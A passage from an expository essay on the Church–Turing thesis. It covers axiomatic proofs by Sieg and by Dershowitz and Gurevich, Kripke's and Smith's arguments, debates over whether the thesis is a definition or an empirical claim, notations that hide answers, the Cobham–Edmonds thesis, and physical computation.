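The earlier machine that adds one to a binary number fits this description. When it starts on 1011, the causal neighbourhood is the last digit, the state "carry" and the link to the next square on the left. G turns the 1 into a 0, moves "carry" one square left and leaves the rest of the tape unchanged. However long the number is, the machine needs only three patterns: a scanned 1, a scanned 0 and a scanned blank.

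Sieg proved that a Turing machine can compute anything computed by a system that satisfies the axioms, given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. The axioms do not mention a tape, and a finite set can describe a page or a diagram as well as a strip, so the theorem largely resolves Gandy's complaint about geometry.

Some researchers regard Turing's and Sieg's arguments together as a proof of the Church–Turing thesis. Sieg claims only a theorem about the systems that meet his criteria. Boker and Dershowitz remark that people whom Turing didn't convince tend not to be convinced by Sieg either. This is unsurprising, because Sieg's axioms make Turing's premises exact without giving much new reason to believe them. But with the premises made exact, a critic knows to look for an effective method in which a single step depends on an unbounded amount of the material on the page, or changes something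 the computor has not recognised.

### Four postulates about algorithms

Gödel once suggested to Church that it might be possible to state axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability, and "to do something on that basis". Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, took up the suggestion. They had two worries about Turing's version. They found it debatable that only finitely many states of mind matter. They also asked how anyone could be certain that a string of symbols can encode every elaborate arrangement of data, since the encoding would itself have to be effective. Their postulates therefore say nothing about minds or strings:

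- I. Sequential time. An algorithm has a collection of states and a rule that gives at most one next state for each.
- II. Abstract state. Each state is a structure, which means a collection of objects with named operations on them. All the states of an algorithm use the same finite list of names, and swapping the objects for others that are related in the same way makes no difference.
- III. Bounded exploration. There is a fixed finite list of expressions such that whenever two states agree on the values of these expressions, the algorithm changes both states in the same way.
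- IV. Only undeniably computable operations are available in the initial states.

Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers a and b satisfies all four assumptions. As long as b is not 0, the algorithm replaces a with b, and b with the remainder when a is divided by b. Starting from 48 and 18, it goes through (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Each step depends only on the values of a, b, 0 and "the remainder of a divided by b", even if the numbers have a million digits.

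By contrast, the instruction "check whether any earlier entry in the list equals the nth entry" violates postulate III, because the number of entries to check grows with n. One has to either spread the search over many steps or include it among the operations available from the start.

The proof has two stages. Gurevich had already shown that every process satisfying postulates I to III has an "abstract state machine" that goes through exactly the same states. Such a machine is a finite list of commands of the form "if these expressions are equal and those are not, give this location that value". A finite list is enough because only finitely many expressions matter, and postulate II implies that what the algorithm does can depend only on which of them have equal values. With four expressions, for example, there are at most 15 patterns of equal and unequal values, so at most 15 groups of commands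 cover every case.

The second stage starts from the assumption that the operations in the initial state are recursive. Each step applies a fixed number of these operations and changes finitely many values, so the operations remain recursive. A recursive procedure can then compute each state from the one before, and so carry out the whole calculation. Church had assumed that single steps are recursive. Dershowitz and Gurevich derive this from limits on what a step consults and on what the algorithm has at the start.

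Without postulate IV, the conclusion would be false. An algorithm could include the halting function h among its initial operations and obtain h(p, x) in one step. This would satisfy postulate III, because the step evaluates only the expression h(p, x). Postulate IV also excludes a built-in operation for telling whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which no Turing machine can do in general. It excludes infinitely precise arithmetic on real numbers as well. Euclid applied his algorithm to lengths as well as whole numbers. With exact lengths, it still satisfies postulates I to III, but no one can carry it out with pencil and paper, because a length may have infinitely many decimals.

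The phrase "undeniably computable" comes close to assuming what the proof is meant to establish. The detailed version makes the phrase exact by requiring the initial operations to be recursive once the objects have been numbered, which Boker and Dershowitz say involves some circularity. In 2005 they had proposed a fourth postulate that avoids it. That postulate requires each object to have exactly one name built up from basic parts, as 3 is written S(S(S(0))), and the initial state to contain only finite data apart from these objects. They later showed that the two versions give the same notion of effectiveness, so the circularity is harmless.

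The more serious doubts concern postulates I to III. Critics say that the proof "moves the goalpost", because one now has to ask whether the postulates cover everything effective. Dershowitz and Gurevich defend postulate II by appealing to experience, arguing that mathematicians have described every kind of static mathematical situation as a structure. Yet they find Kleene's similar appeal to experience for the thesis itself unconvincing, because Newtonian mechanics lasted much longer than seventy years before physicists found it lacking. By that standard, the record of structures can't be conclusive either. But that record is longer and more varied, and the postulates are easier to assess one at a time than the thesis is as a whole, so the proof probably reduces the doubt as well as moving it.

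### Calculation as deduction

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a derivation that makes no assumptions about the clerk's eyesight or memory. He treats a calculation as a deduction whose premises are the instructions and the input. If the instructions are to store 2 in r and then add 3 to r, for instance, it follows that r ends up holding 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

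1. Every calculation is a mathematical deduction from the instructions.
2. One can express the steps of any mathematical argument in first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of objects. Kripke calls this Hilbert's thesis.
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic, then there is a formal proof of it from those premises.
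4. A Turing machine can find every formal proof in first-order logic.

Therefore a Turing machine can do every calculation that a person can. Step 4 comes from the second argument in section 9 of Turing's paper, in which a machine lists provable formulas until it reaches one that means the nth digit is 1 or one that means it is 0. The machine prints that digit and begins searching for the next.

Without the completeness theorem, a conclusion might follow from the instructions but have no formal proof for the machine to find. This happens in second-order logic, which also allows statements about every set of numbers. Every truth about the whole numbers, including whether any given machine halts, follows from a finite list of second-order axioms. If a calculation could be any second-order deduction, and a deduction only required that the conclusion follow in this sense, the halting function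 would count as calculable. The argument therefore depends heavily on Hilbert's thesis. The name is misleading, since Hilbert regarded second-order logic as indispensable.

The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that the argument is circular. A calculation counts as a proof in part because one can check it mechanically. But if some effective method went beyond Turing machines, it might check proofs in a stronger logic, and then first-order logic would not cover every calculation. Boker and Dershowitz quote Kripke as saying of a program whose steps can't be expressed in first-order logic, "I don't regard it as a computation at all". This saves the argument by restricting what counts as a computation, and a sceptic need not accept that restriction. The derivation is still useful as a second line of support, since someone who rejects Turing's assumptions about states of mind can accept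 Kripke's premises.

### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel used the completeness theorem to show that an informal concept can have an exact boundary. His example was validity, for arguments stated in first-order logic. If an argument has a formal proof, it is valid in the informal sense, because the rules of proof plainly never lead from truth to falsehood. If an argument is informally valid, no mathematical structure makes its premises true and its conclusion false, because such a structure would be a counterexample. By the completeness theorem, every argument without such a counterexample has a formal proof. The informally valid arguments are therefore exactly those with a formal proof.

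Smith makes the same move for computability. The lower class consists of the Turing-computable functions, which everyone agrees are effectively calculable. For the upper class he uses machines that the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky described in the 1950s. These machines work on a network of labelled points joined by links. The network can grow without limit, but there are only finitely many kinds of label, each point has a bounded number of links, and each step changes only a patch of bounded size. Such machines compute only recursive functions. The squeeze is then:

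Turing-computable ⊆ effectively calculable ⊆ computable on a network = Turing-computable

Here ⊆ means that every function in the class on the left is also in the class on the right.

Squeezing works even if the informal concept is somewhat vague. People may disagree about whether some procedure is an effective method, but if every reasonable way of settling the disagreement stays between the two classes, every such way gives the same functions. So vagueness alone, which was Kleene's reason for thinking the thesis unprovable, does not rule out a proof. Turing's argument is similar in that the functions his clerk can compute, for any choice of B and L, form a generous upper limit, and a machine that sees one square can compute all of them.

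The only claim still in doubt is that a network machine can compute every effectively calculable function. A network can represent a page or a diagram more directly than a tape can, but Dershowitz and Gurevich point out that an algorithm need not fit the constraints on Kolmogorov's machines. Someone writing an algorithm might treat a long division as one step, for example. Smith can answer that he limits what one instruction may demand, so a clerk would have to break the division into smaller steps. This limit makes the claim hard to deny for the sharpened informal concept. The everyday idea of computing has no such limit, so the squeezing argument does not apply to it.

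### An unrestricted thesis

Peter Shor, known for his work on quantum algorithms, objected that the 2008 proof's axioms still needed justifying and left out quantum and probabilistic computation. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True*, replies that the proof was only about algorithms in the 1930s sense, which proceed one bounded step at a time. He expects similar proofs to be possible for other well-understood kinds of algorithm, including quantum circuits. But he denies that the thesis can hold for every kind of algorithm that people can carry out in the real world with enough resources.

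He argues in part that the concept of an algorithm keeps growing. It now covers parallel, analogue, quantum and learning algorithms, much as "number" came to cover complex and infinite numbers, so it would be rash to claim that all future kinds will share a property. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the unrestricted thesis is false.

Gurevich offers Google Translate as a more direct challenge. If every request to translate an English text into Russian carries a unique identifier, the same text sent twice counts as two inputs. The requests and their translations then form a function, which is infinite if the service runs forever. A Turing machine that computed this function would have to encode English slang that nobody has invented yet, and how the service will translate it. Gurevich considers that absurd. Since the service does produce the translations in practice,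 he concludes that the function is effectively computable but not Turing-computable.

He expects opponents to reply that Google Translate isn't really an algorithm, because it depends on huge amounts of training data and keeps changing its program. He predicts that this reply will sound less convincing as such systems become familiar. But the reply has a principled basis, because nobody can write down the whole method before it is used. Kleene gave the same reason against Gödel.

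One can also treat the changes as input. Boker and Dershowitz describe a model of interactive systems that applies the same function in every round to the previous round's result and new outside input. If new training data and program updates count as input, each round may well be Turing-computable, and the unpredictable part comes from the people who supply the data. Similarly, a weather station pairs every date with a temperature, and perhaps no Turing machine could compute that pairing, but the station doesn't calculate the temperature from the date.

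The example also has a gap. It is plausible that no machine matches an endless record of translations, but the absurdity of predicting slang does not prove it, because a function is Turing-computable if some machine gives the right values, even if nobody could ever know which machine it is. Over any finite lifetime of the service, a long enough table would match the record exactly. Gurevich similarly says that a real compiler, a program that translates source code for a computer to run, accepts only finitely many source programs, so the thesis is true of it but uninteresting.

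The challenge therefore depends on Google Translate running forever, which Gurevich agrees is an absurd idealisation. He expects people to conclude that the unrestricted thesis is either false or meaningless. The example does not refute the thesis, but it shows how much the derivations depend on a settled concept of calculation. Turing, Sieg, and Dershowitz and Gurevich could all argue for a bound on each step because people in the 1930s broadly agreed on what following a calculation involves. If "algorithm" also covers whatever people may later call an algorithm, there is no agreed list of limits to start from, and a proof for one kind of algorithm need not apply to the next.

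## Definition, empirical claim or both

In 1954 Turing discussed a claim closely related to his thesis, that every systematic method corresponds to a puzzle of substituting some symbols for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", because its status is "something between a theorem and a definition".

The axiomatic proofs don't remove this difficulty because, as the encyclopedia points out, the claim that their axioms are correct is another unproved thesis of much the same kind. That claim might be a decision about how to use a word, a truth about a concept or a fact about human beings, and different evidence would count against it in each case.

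### A stipulation

Church held that "effectively calculable" had no exact meaning until someone gave it one. On that view the thesis stipulates a meaning, and a stipulation cannot be false. This definition also simplifies logic, because "no method exists" then means "no Turing machine exists", so a proof of the second claim establishes the first without further argument.

A stipulation can still be unhelpful. Suppose logicians in 1925 had agreed to use "calculable" for the primitive recursive functions. They could later have correctly proved that Ackermann's function was not calculable. But a patient person could have calculated its values, and people who relied on the definition might have stopped looking for methods that exist.

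Church treated his proposal as more than a choice of words. In 1940 he wrote that Turing's work strongly supported the definition as an adequate representation of "the empirical notion" of an effective calculation. Olszewski, who quotes this remark, thinks the thesis fits only one of the four kinds of definition that Church distinguished in logic. That kind resembles a "real" definition, which is meant to state what a thing is. A definition of this kind needs a justification, and Church had offered one.

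### A truth about meaning

The logician Elliott Mendelson argued in 1990 that the thesis has the same standing as definitions that mathematicians accept without calling them theses. One of his examples is the limit of a sequence, which mathematicians once described as a value that the terms get closer and closer to. The modern definition requires that for every margin, however small, all the terms from some point on lie within that margin of the limit. Mathematicians don't regard this as a hypothesis about limits, and Mendelson saw no reason to treat Turing's definition differently.

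He also rejected Kleene's view that a vague, intuitive concept can't appear in a proof. He called the argument for the easy half of the thesis, that people can calculate whatever a Turing machine computes, "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics". This argument shows that the hard half could in principle be proved, but the encyclopedia notes that it does not prove it.

The comparison with limits also suggests a different reading. The terms of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … get closer and closer to both 0 and −1. The modern definition of a limit accepts only 0, so it corrected the old description as well as making it exact. One could say that mathematicians had always meant the corrected version, or that they replaced a rough concept with a better one.

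### An explication

Carnap called such a replacement an explication, and in 1950 he gave four criteria for judging one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. His example was "fish". Everyday speakers had counted whales as fish, but zoologists excluded them, accepting less similarity to the old concept because the narrower class supports many more generalisations.

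Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, call the Church–Turing thesis a rare and unusually successful explication. Turing's definition does well on all four criteria for an explication. It is exact and fairly simple, and it covers every effective method anyone has examined. It has also been fruitful. Gödel's 1931 proof of his incompleteness theorem concerned one particular formal system, but Turing's definition let him define a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, and so extend the theorem to every consistent system with enough arithmetic.

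An inexact concept may have more than one good explication. Carnap thought that "probability" had covered two ideas, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that each needed its own exact version. De Benedetto (2021) similarly argues in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure* that Sieg's axioms and those of Dershowitz and Gurevich explicate calculability in two different ways. Sieg's axioms draw on Turing's analysis of a person calculating, while Dershowitz and Gurevich's draw on Kolmogorov's analysis of an algorithm. De Benedetto therefore adds a semi-formal account between the vague concept and the formal one, and this account can differ from one explication to another. It is close to Smith's sharpened informal level. The same functions are calculable on both accounts, but what counts as one step can differ, as it does in long division.

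Carnap held that an explication is more or less satisfactory, never true or false. It can leave out cases that the old concept covered, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Logicians' use of the Church–Turing thesis is hard to reconcile with this view, because it doesn't allow for such omissions. They prove that no Turing machine solves a problem and conclude that nobody will find an effective method for it. If even one effective method computed a function that no Turing machine can, that inference would be unsafe, however simple and fruitful Turing's definition was.

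### A concept that was still open

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for the fact that past use of a word never settles every possible case. If an animal looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, we might not know whether to call it a cat. Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher of mathematics, has argued that calculability had open texture before the 1930s. On his view, the logicians partly fixed the concept's boundary rather than simply discovering it.

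Turing made a related comparison in handwritten notes, likening the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well enough until they have to classify rhubarb, coal gas or a lettuce that somebody has eaten. To prove that no systematic method exists, one must be able to say of any proposed method whether it is allowed.

Usage in 1930 did leave open such questions as whether a method could toss a coin or had to come with a proof that it would always finish. But some of these choices do not affect which functions are computable. If a coin-tossing method always stops and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds, a machine can compute the same function by working through all the possible sequences of heads and tails and taking the majority answer. Smith's squeezing argument extends this point to every reasonable way of making the concept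 more precise.

Anyone who thinks the choice mattered therefore needs a precise definition that fits earlier usage just as well but picks out a different class of functions. Kalmár came close to offering one.

### Kalmár's argument

In 1959 Kalmár published an argument against the plausibility of the thesis. He used a function closely related to the halting function, but the argument is easier to follow with the halting function itself. To find h(p, x), that is, whether machine p halts on input x, we alternate between running p on x for a while and looking for a proof, by any correct argument, that it will never halt. If the machine halts, running it will eventually show this; otherwise, we may find a proof that it doesn't.

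If the Church–Turing thesis is true, Kalmár reasoned, then no effective method calculates h, so this procedure must fail for some input. It can't fail when the machine halts, so some machine must run forever on some input although no correct argument of any kind could establish that it does. Nobody could identify such a case, because that would require showing that the machine never halts. Kalmár found this consequence too strange to believe.

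Whether this procedure is effective depends on what counts as "any correct argument". If some machine can print a list of all the permitted arguments, the procedure is effective. But then the list must lack an argument for some machine that never halts, since otherwise a Turing machine could search the list and compute h. This follows from the theorem about h, without the thesis. If no machine can print such a list, the person will sometimes need a new idea, and an effective method can't require one. The procedure could then succeed on every input without contradicting the thesis. So the thesis doesn't imply that there are truths nobody could ever prove.

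Kalmár was willing to allow that a function can be effectively calculable without one uniform method. The words can be used that way, and if they are, his argument is some evidence of open texture. It is a much weaker objection to the thesis as logicians now state it.

### A hypothesis about people

Post held that the thesis is a discovery about human powers and needs continual checking. This view explains why unsolvability results seem to be about us. Olszewski adds that the limits Turing sets on his clerk have to match the real limits of people who calculate. Post thought that checking the thesis would require studying all the ways the human mind can set up a finite process. Gandy similarly thought that only a theory of intelligence could properly justify Gödel's objection to Turing, and that psychology and neurophysiology were far from providing one.

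It is hard to see what observation could refute the hypothesis, though. If a woman answered questions about whether machines halt, a long enough table would match any finite record of her answers, as with Google Translate, so we would have to watch her forever. Olszewski reports that William Thomas made a similar point about machines in 1972. We would also need another way to know that her answers were correct for the machines that never halt.

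Rescorla considers a woman with a mysterious faculty who "just knows" the values of an uncomputable function. Even if all her answers were correct, they would not refute the Church–Turing thesis. Turing's limits are compatible with such a faculty and imply only that she isn't computing when she uses it. To produce a counterexample, she would have to write instructions that other people could follow without sharing her gift. We would then examine those instructions, much as mathematicians examined Ackermann's definition, and would not need to examine her brain.

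The table gives what would count against the thesis on each reading, with the nearest case so far.

| Reading | What would count against the thesis | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulation | Nothing could make it false. It would be unhelpful if people found methods for problems that it labels unsolvable. | "Calculable" used to mean "primitive recursive" |
| Truth about meaning | A method that plainly meets the conditions for effectiveness, for a function that no Turing machine computes | Kreisel's function about proofs, which turned out to be computable |
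| Explication | A rival concept that does better on Carnap's criteria | Polynomial-time computation, if the purpose is practical |
| Fixing of an open concept | An equally faithful sharpening that gives other functions. The thesis would then be one choice among several. | Kalmár's use of any correct argument |
| Empirical hypothesis | A person who calculates a function that no Turing machine computes, with good reason to expect the answers to stay right | Gödel's suggestion that the mind keeps developing |

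An effective method for computing the halting function would count against the Church–Turing thesis whether we read the thesis as a definition, an empirical claim or both. This may be why logicians can use the thesis without agreeing on what kind of claim it is.

### Notations that contain the answers

All five readings assume that we know which function a machine computes, but the function depends on the notation. In a harmless example from Rescorla, a machine doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for n, it computes 2n. If n + 1 strokes stand for n, it computes 2n + 1. If the input follows the second convention and the output the first, it computes 2n + 2.

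Other notations do more damage. Number the Turing machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each start on a blank tape. To refer to machine n, write the numeral for 2n if the machine halts and the numeral for 2n + 1 if it doesn't. If machines 0 and 3 halt and machines 1 and 2 run forever, the notation begins like this:

| Number | Does that machine halt? | How to write the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 |
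| 1 | no | 3 |
| 2 | no | 5 |
| 3 | yes | 6 |

In this notation, no two numbers share a numeral, and a simple machine "computes" the halting function by checking whether its input is even. Rescorla uses a similar trick for any infinite set of numbers that leaves out infinitely many others, including the code numbers of the theorems of standard arithmetic. He concludes that Turing's argument has a gap, because Turing's limits concern how the clerk handles symbols, and a clerk who uses this notation obeys all of them.

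So we need a rule for acceptable notations. The obvious one is that people must be able to compute how to write each number. This rule excludes the notation above, because nobody could write 1 in it without knowing whether machine 1 halts. Rescorla calls the rule circular. Casanova and Santini (2017), in *On the relation between representations and computability*, object more strongly that it is meaningless to call a notation computable or uncomputable, because computability applies only to what is on the tape, and we need a notation before there is anything on the tape.

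A better rule refers only to Turing machines and to adding one. Some machine must turn the numeral for any n into the numeral for n + 1. The parity notation fails this test. If a machine could go from 0 to 3, then to 5, then to 6 and so on, a second machine could take an ordinary numeral n, make n such moves starting from 0 and check whether the result was even. The second machine would then compute the halting function from ordinary numerals, which is impossible.

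Every notation that passes allows exactly the usual functions, provided that its numerals have marked ends. A machine can translate an ordinary numeral by counting up from 0 in the new notation, and translate back by counting up until it finds a match. An example from Casanova and Santini shows why the marked ends matter. Suppose two binary numbers are written outwards from the head's starting square, one on each side, with nothing to distinguish a blank from a 0. If a machine correctly reports after s steps that the numbers are equal, it can't have looked more than s squares away in either direction. It will therefore still report that they are equal if we change a digit beyond that distance. So no machine can compare two numbers in this notation, although one can easily do so if end marks are added. Casanova and Santini propose an extra axiom for models of computation, that a machine must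 be able to enumerate the objects it works on. This axiom is close in spirit to the rule about adding one.

Rescorla could still ask why a notation has to make adding one easy, if not because people can intuitively compute it. One reason is that the whole numbers are what one gets by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding one, so a notation that obscures this operation obscures what makes them numbers. This reason doesn't mention computing. Accepting the rule means giving special status to a single function, which takes much less than a general concept of computability. It would therefore be too strong to call every such rule circular, although a defender of Turing does have to add something that Turing's list of limits leaves out.

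Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing's analysis against the charge in 2010. One possible defense is that Turing's own machines start on a blank tape, so there is no input in which to encode the answers. But the same problem then arises with the output. A machine that prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever would give every value of the halting function to a reader who assigned the squares with a 1 to the halting machines and the squares with a 0 to the others. To exclude this, we must require the reader to number the squares in order, which is again a requirement about counting.

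### Feasible computation

Like the Church–Turing thesis, the Cobham–Edmonds thesis links an informal concept to a formal one, but it has much weaker support. It equates feasible computation with computation in polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of n symbols never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve.

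Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each suggested the idea in 1965. Edmonds had found a fast way to form as many pairs as possible from a group in which only some people are willing to work together. If there are 50 people and 100 willing pairs, trying every set of pairs takes up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, attempts. Edmonds's method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of people times the number of willing pairs, which is about 250,000 in this case.

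A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time. For an input of only two symbols it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second. A method that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential and so counts as infeasible, but it needs only about a thousand steps for an input of 1,000 symbols. It stays faster than the n¹⁰⁰ method until the input has roughly 174,000 symbols, when both methods would take too long to be practical.

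Ladha and colleagues reply that such cases hardly ever arise. Some problems provably need n¹⁰⁰ steps, but logicians construct them by diagonalization solely to be hard. For problems people care about, the exponent tends to fall once someone finds a polynomial method. For factoring polynomials, it fell from 8 to 6 and then to about 3. Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is empirical, and it doesn't make n¹⁰⁰ steps feasible.

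The usual reason for not setting a stricter limit, such as n², is that a combination of feasible methods should also be feasible. But suppose seven programs run one after another, each taking the square of its input length in steps and producing an output of that length. The first takes n² steps, the second n⁴, and the seventh n¹²⁸. It is hard to believe that the whole sequence is feasible, and if it isn't, then combining feasible methods doesn't always produce a feasible one.

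In their July 2026 paper, Ladha and colleagues claim that the literature supports the Cobham–Edmonds thesis only with evidence such as the agreement between different machine models and the usefulness of P. They try to supply arguments like those for the Church–Turing thesis. They begin with Turing's clerk, but allow only a feasible amount of paper and a feasible number of steps. The result is a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but nothing in the argument requires that limit to be polynomial. They also adapt Gandy's analysis of machines, but have to assume that if f(n) steps are feasible, so are about f(n)² steps. Kripke's argument needs a formal system that captures feasible reasoning, and existing proposals already assume that feasible means polynomial.

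Ladha and colleagues then argue that such attempts must fail for now. If one could show that a clerk with limited resources can solve exactly the problems in P, a similar argument should work for a clerk with a coin and BPP, the class for polynomial-time methods that toss coins and may err. Nobody knows whether P and BPP are the same. They infer that a sufficiently precise argument would settle whether the two classes are equal, and they don't expect philosophy to solve a hard open problem in mathematics. This inference seems too quick, because one can justify two definitions separately without knowing whether they agree, as logicians could have done with Church's and Turing's before anyone proved them equivalent. The argument is stronger if tossing a coin is itself feasible, because then "feasible" can't mean exactly P unless P and BPP are equal.

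The thesis therefore works best as an explication. It gives up some similarity to the informal concept, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish, and gains a class that stays the same across ordinary machine models. Computer scientists can accept the mismatch at n¹⁰⁰ steps, but it would be a counterexample to the claim that the two concepts cover exactly the same problems. No such case is known for the Church–Turing thesis, largely because the informal idea of "finitely many steps", unlike "few enough steps", has a sharp boundary before anyone defines it formally.

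### Which levels a claim joins

Some of the disagreement about the Church–Turing thesis disappears once we specify which levels of definition a claim connects. Moving from the everyday notion of computing to that of an effective method involves reasonable choices, so explication or open texture describes this step best. The claim that Turing machines can compute anything an effective method can is much closer to a theorem. The equivalence of Turing machines and the lambda calculus is a theorem, and a claim about what people will ever manage to work out is empirical.

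On this mixed reading, Turing's phrase "something between a theorem and a definition" is quite accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the definition is Church's proposal and the theorem is Turing's result that the thesis follows from his account of human computation. There is no proof that this account is correct.

The distinction affects what an unsolvability proof establishes. Such a proof, together with the link between the formal definition and effective methods, shows that no effective method calculates the halting function. The further conclusion that nobody will ever be able to answer every halting question by any means also requires a claim about human psychology, which Gödel's objection casts doubt on.

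The mixed reading still lets one take Turing's limits either as facts about human abilities or as part of the idea of an effective method. If they are facts about abilities, the discovery of someone with unlimited memory would enlarge the class of effective methods, and the link to Turing machines would be partly empirical. If they are part of the idea, the discovery would not change the class. Hao Wang apparently saw the same choice, since Olszewski reports his view that the thesis becomes provable once one removes the empirical element from effective calculability. The thesis is then more secure, but it has no bearing on what people might achieve in other ways, or on physical devices that no clerk could imitate.

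## What physical systems can compute

The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. The arguments of Turing, Sieg and Kripke don't establish this, because their premises concern a person who follows instructions. Magnets, clouds and beams of light also change state in orderly ways, and perhaps one of them could supply the values of a function that no person following instructions with pencil and paper can calculate.

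### Two theses under one name

Writers often treat the two theses as one. In *Church-Turing thesis*, a 2016 entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Sevilla Molina and Rogstad first state the thesis for "effectively computable" functions, then restate it for every function "which can be computed by physical means", adding in a footnote, "So no hypercomputers". As evidence they mention the equivalence of Turing machines and the lambda calculus. But the logicians who devised these models were describing step-by-step calculation, so the equivalence is not evidence about what a physical system such as a magnet might do.

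The computer scientist Allen Newell made the same inference in 1980, concluding from the equivalence of the formal definitions that there is a most general kind of machine. That same year, Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to distinguish the two theses explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the confusion comes partly from vocabulary. In logic, a "mechanical" procedure is one that needs no insight, so "Turing machines can do anything mechanical" states the original thesis, although it sounds like a claim about machinery.

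The physical thesis implies the original one if we allow physical systems as much time and storage as we allow the clerk, because clerks are physical and machines can carry out effective methods. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the Church–Turing thesis as a special case of a principle about physics. The original thesis doesn't imply the physical one. A device that computed the halting function would refute the physical thesis, but it would refute the original thesis only if a person could do the device's work by hand.

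### Whether a rock computes

To assess the physical thesis, we need to know when a physical system computes a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* starts with an early answer from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On this view, a system carries out a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the transitions match. If the computation goes from s₁ to s₂, a system in a state paired with s₁ must go into a state paired with s₂.

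Putnam himself showed in 1988 how little this requires. Traffic lights that go from red to green to amber and back to red form a simple finite automaton, that is, a machine with finitely many states and no tape. Now take a rock that warms up on a sunny morning, and label its temperatures like this:

| Temperature of the rock | 10 °C | 11 °C | 12 °C | 13 °C | 14 °C | 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
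| Label | red | green | amber | red | green | amber |

The traffic lights must go from red to green. The rock counts as red at 10 °C and 13 °C, and its next temperatures, 11 °C and 14 °C respectively, both count as green. The other transitions also match, so the rock implements the traffic lights.

The same trick works for any other automaton. As long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state, we can label its state at each moment with the state the automaton would be in. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs and outputs. The result is weaker for automata whose inputs and outputs we pair with particular physical events. A system that produces the right outputs then implements every automaton that would produce them, however different their inner workings.

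If any labelling were allowed, the physical thesis would be false for a silly reason. We could label the successive states of an everlasting rock with the values of the halting function, much as Rescorla's notations hide the answers in the numerals. (Descriptions of systems as agents face a similar problem.)

The philosophers Jack Copeland and David Chalmers reply that the labelling must also hold for what would have happened in other conditions. The rock's labelling fails because on a cool evening a rock at 10 °C goes to 9 °C, so "red" doesn't reliably lead to "green". The requirement is harder to meet when the computation has inputs. A machine that adds one to 1011 passes through the tapes 1011, 1010, 1000 and 1100, and we could use these to label four moments of the rock's morning. But nothing we could do to the rock would count as giving it 111 instead and getting 1000 back. A pocket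 calculator meets the requirement. Copeland also objects that the rock does none of the computing, because the person who labels it has to know the whole run beforehand.

Others require each labelled state to cause the next. The rock fails this test because the sun, not the rock's being at 10 °C, makes it reach 11 °C. Chalmers adds that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system, so each digit on a tape, for example, must have its own physical place. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires states with the same label to be physically similar, whereas our scheme gives 10 °C and 13 °C the same label but not the temperatures between them. In a 2024 book, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a condition meant to cover all of these requirements. We must be able to learn no more about the course of the computation from the exact physical state than from its label.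 The rock fails this condition because we can tell from its temperature, but not from its label, whether this is the first red or the second.

With restrictions like these, a rock no longer implements everything. On the causal account it still computes something, because every object has some causal structure. Chalmers accepts this, but people who reject it add a requirement about users or functions. On the semantic account, a system computes only if its states represent something. This fits minds and calculators, but computer scientists' definitions of computation don't mention representation. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a system whose parts have the function of processing inputs according to a rule. This account makes the best sense of mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, it has correctly computed some other function on the causal account, but has gone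 wrong on the mechanistic account.

Whether a rock computes something trivial hardly matters for the physical thesis, since a Turing machine could compute that too. The important requirements here are those about causes and other inputs, because they exclude labels that already contain the answers.

### Bold and modest versions

In 1985 two physicists independently proposed physical versions of the thesis. Stephen Wolfram proposed that universal computers can simulate any physical system. David Deutsch proposed that a universal machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. He described a universal quantum computer and claimed, without proof, that it could do this. He didn't choose a Turing machine because in classical physics a pendulum can be at any of a continuum of positions, and he argued that a machine working with separate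 symbols can't reproduce them all perfectly. Copeland and Oron Shagrir later replaced perfect simulation with simulation to any chosen degree of accuracy, so that a Turing machine could again be a candidate.

Piccinini calls such theses bold because they cover every physical process, including those that nobody could use to compute. They are easy to refute. Suppose a detector next to a radioactive sample runs forever, writing 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. As with functions, there are far more possible endless records than Turing machines. If decay is truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests, then with probability one no Turing machine produces the detector's record.

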